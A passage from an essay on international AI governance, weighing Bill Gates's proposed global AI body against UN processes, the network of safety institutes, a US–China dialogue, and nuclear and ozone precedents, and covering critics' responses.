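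The UN's two processes have a wider membership. The Global Dialogue first met in Geneva in July 2026 (Puliafito, 2026, *Come governare le ia*). If governments agreed on a limit for AI, the UN's scientific panel could tell them when to tighten it, as the ozone treaty's expert panels do.

The safety institutes have the most useful skills, because their staff test models. In December 2025 their network dropped "safety" from its name and became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The institutes could provide the technical staff of an inspectorate if China joined, but the American institute has lost funding and influence at home.

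The US–China dialogue has no staff or headquarters, but it includes the two governments that any serious agreement needs. It could develop slowly, as arms control did. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union set up a small joint commission where each could question whether the other was keeping their arms treaties. An AI version could begin by agreeing on what counts as an incident, then let experts from each side question the other's account. That would be much less than Gates asked for in August, but it is probably the most promising route to what he proposed.

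### One organisation or several?

In spring 2023, OpenAI's founders proposed an international agency for superintelligence, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, backed the idea. By 2024 the search for a single solution had faded, according to Klein and Patrick's Carnegie Endowment paper, *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024). They expected a "regime complex", a set of overlapping institutions with different members and no one in overall charge.

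One proposal divides the work into building scientific knowledge, setting standards, sharing AI's benefits and protecting collective security. Each task needs a different group of countries. Every country has an interest in cheap medical AI, while a handful could agree on military restraint. Climate policy is already divided this way, with one body for the science, others for funding, and several treaties. Governments can also start some of the AI institutions without a treaty, which matters in Washington because the Senate must approve treaties by a two-thirds vote.

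Klein and Patrick acknowledged that separate bodies might duplicate one another's work or leave gaps between them, and that a country that disliked one body's rules could look for a friendlier body or found its own. They warned that the United States and China were especially likely to do this. China's Shanghai organisation, two years later, is a fair example.

Gates's three precedents are separate systems with different members and staff, so they support the Carnegie view more than his. It would be odd to ask the same officials to inspect data centres, audit national regulators and pay for farming advice in Malawi.

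Separate organisations are probably best for most things, but testing frontier models may be an exception. If a developer could choose between a strict inspectorate and a lenient one, it would choose the lenient one, and the strict one's members would have to accept the lenient one's result or ban the model. Governments could avoid this by agreeing on a single set of minimum tests for dangerous models, even if several bodies used them.

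### Starting with a few countries

The small group that Gates wants to start with would probably include South Korea and Japan as well as the United States, China, Taiwan and the Netherlands. Starting with a small group has a good precedent. After India tested a nuclear device in 1974, seven countries that sold nuclear technology met in London to agree on export rules. The seven included the United States and the Soviet Union, which were then at the height of their own arms race. That group now has 48 members.

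Taiwan would be an immediate problem, because China does not accept it as a state and would not join an ordinary treaty organisation alongside it. The Asia-Pacific forum that Trump and Xi attended in Shenzhen avoids this by admitting "economies" rather than states, and Taiwan is a member under the name Chinese Taipei. An AI group could do the same, and could also invite the Netherlands, which is not in the forum.

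The countries left out have a serious objection, because AI could harm their people under rules they had no say in. A Kenyan clerk could lose her job to an American model, for example, or someone could use a Chinese model to steal from a Kenyan bank. A UN advisory body reported in 2024 that seven countries belonged to all seven of the leading AI governance initiatives outside the UN, while 118 belonged to none. At the Shanghai conference in July, Guterres said that AI "cannot be governed by a handful of countries or a handful of companies", Xinhua reported.

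Countries that stayed out would also weaken the group, because a developer could publish a banned model from one of them and criminals could run copies there. The ozone treaty is a possible precedent for bringing them in. China and India stayed out until its members agreed in 1990 to pay for poorer countries' new equipment, and both then joined. A small AI group could make its first rules by itself, but it should offer others money, access to models and a vote by a fixed date, because early members would otherwise have little reason to give up control.

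### Gates's campaign since August

Gates has sought countries' support mostly by talking to their leaders. On the day he published the essay, he told Reuters he hoped to see Xi Jinping in November and planned to see Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, in the autumn. He said Xi "might be surprised by how vehement I am", according to AsiaOne's *Bill Gates, alarmed by AI, has policy ideas he wants to discuss* (2026). Gates has known Xi for years and met him in Beijing in 2023. As of early December, there seem to be no reports that they met in November.

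By mid-September Gates had also spoken to Trump and his team. His foundation promised at least $1 billion over two years to widen access to AI in education, health care and agriculture, and to help models work in more languages. He announced a coalition for global access the following week, according to CBS News. The foundation's money may help his case in poorer countries, which have more reason to join an organisation that benefits them. Secolo d'Italia's *IA, parla Bill Gates* (2026) reports that in October he told the Vatican's newspaper that AI was more dangerous than nuclear weapons and could do more good than nuclear energy, and urged governments to lead.

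No government appears to have endorsed the international body Gates proposed. In August, China's foreign ministry did not immediately answer Reuters' questions about his plans. Trump and Xi set up their alert channel a month later, but no public evidence connects it to Gates.

The fullest reply came from the Boston Global Forum, a non-profit that has worked on AI governance for about a decade. It agrees with Gates about the danger and the lack of a plan, but finds all three of his proposals "incomplete at the point of enforcement". The forum argues that a token tax would miss models run on private hardware, because their use produces no bill, and that an agreement nobody can verify is only a declaration. It also doubts that two powers could trust each other with AI when citizens in one have far less ability to check their government.

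The criticism is sound, and Gates has not answered it. The forum's remedy is less convincing. The forum wants to build limits and human command into AI chips, a project it already promotes as "Constitution Silicon". Such chips would take years to replace the ones now in use, and China would have to believe that an American design contained no hidden controls.

Gates could fund some of this work himself while governments hesitate. *Philanthropy's Urgent Opportunity to Create the Interim International AI Institution* proposes that charitable donors set up a temporary body before states create a permanent one. His foundation spends about $9 billion a year and could easily pay for a few hundred experts to develop tests that American and Chinese officials both trust, but it could not give those experts the right to enter a data centre. Governments might also be wary of an AI body that depended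 on one American donor, particularly one who made his fortune at Microsoft.
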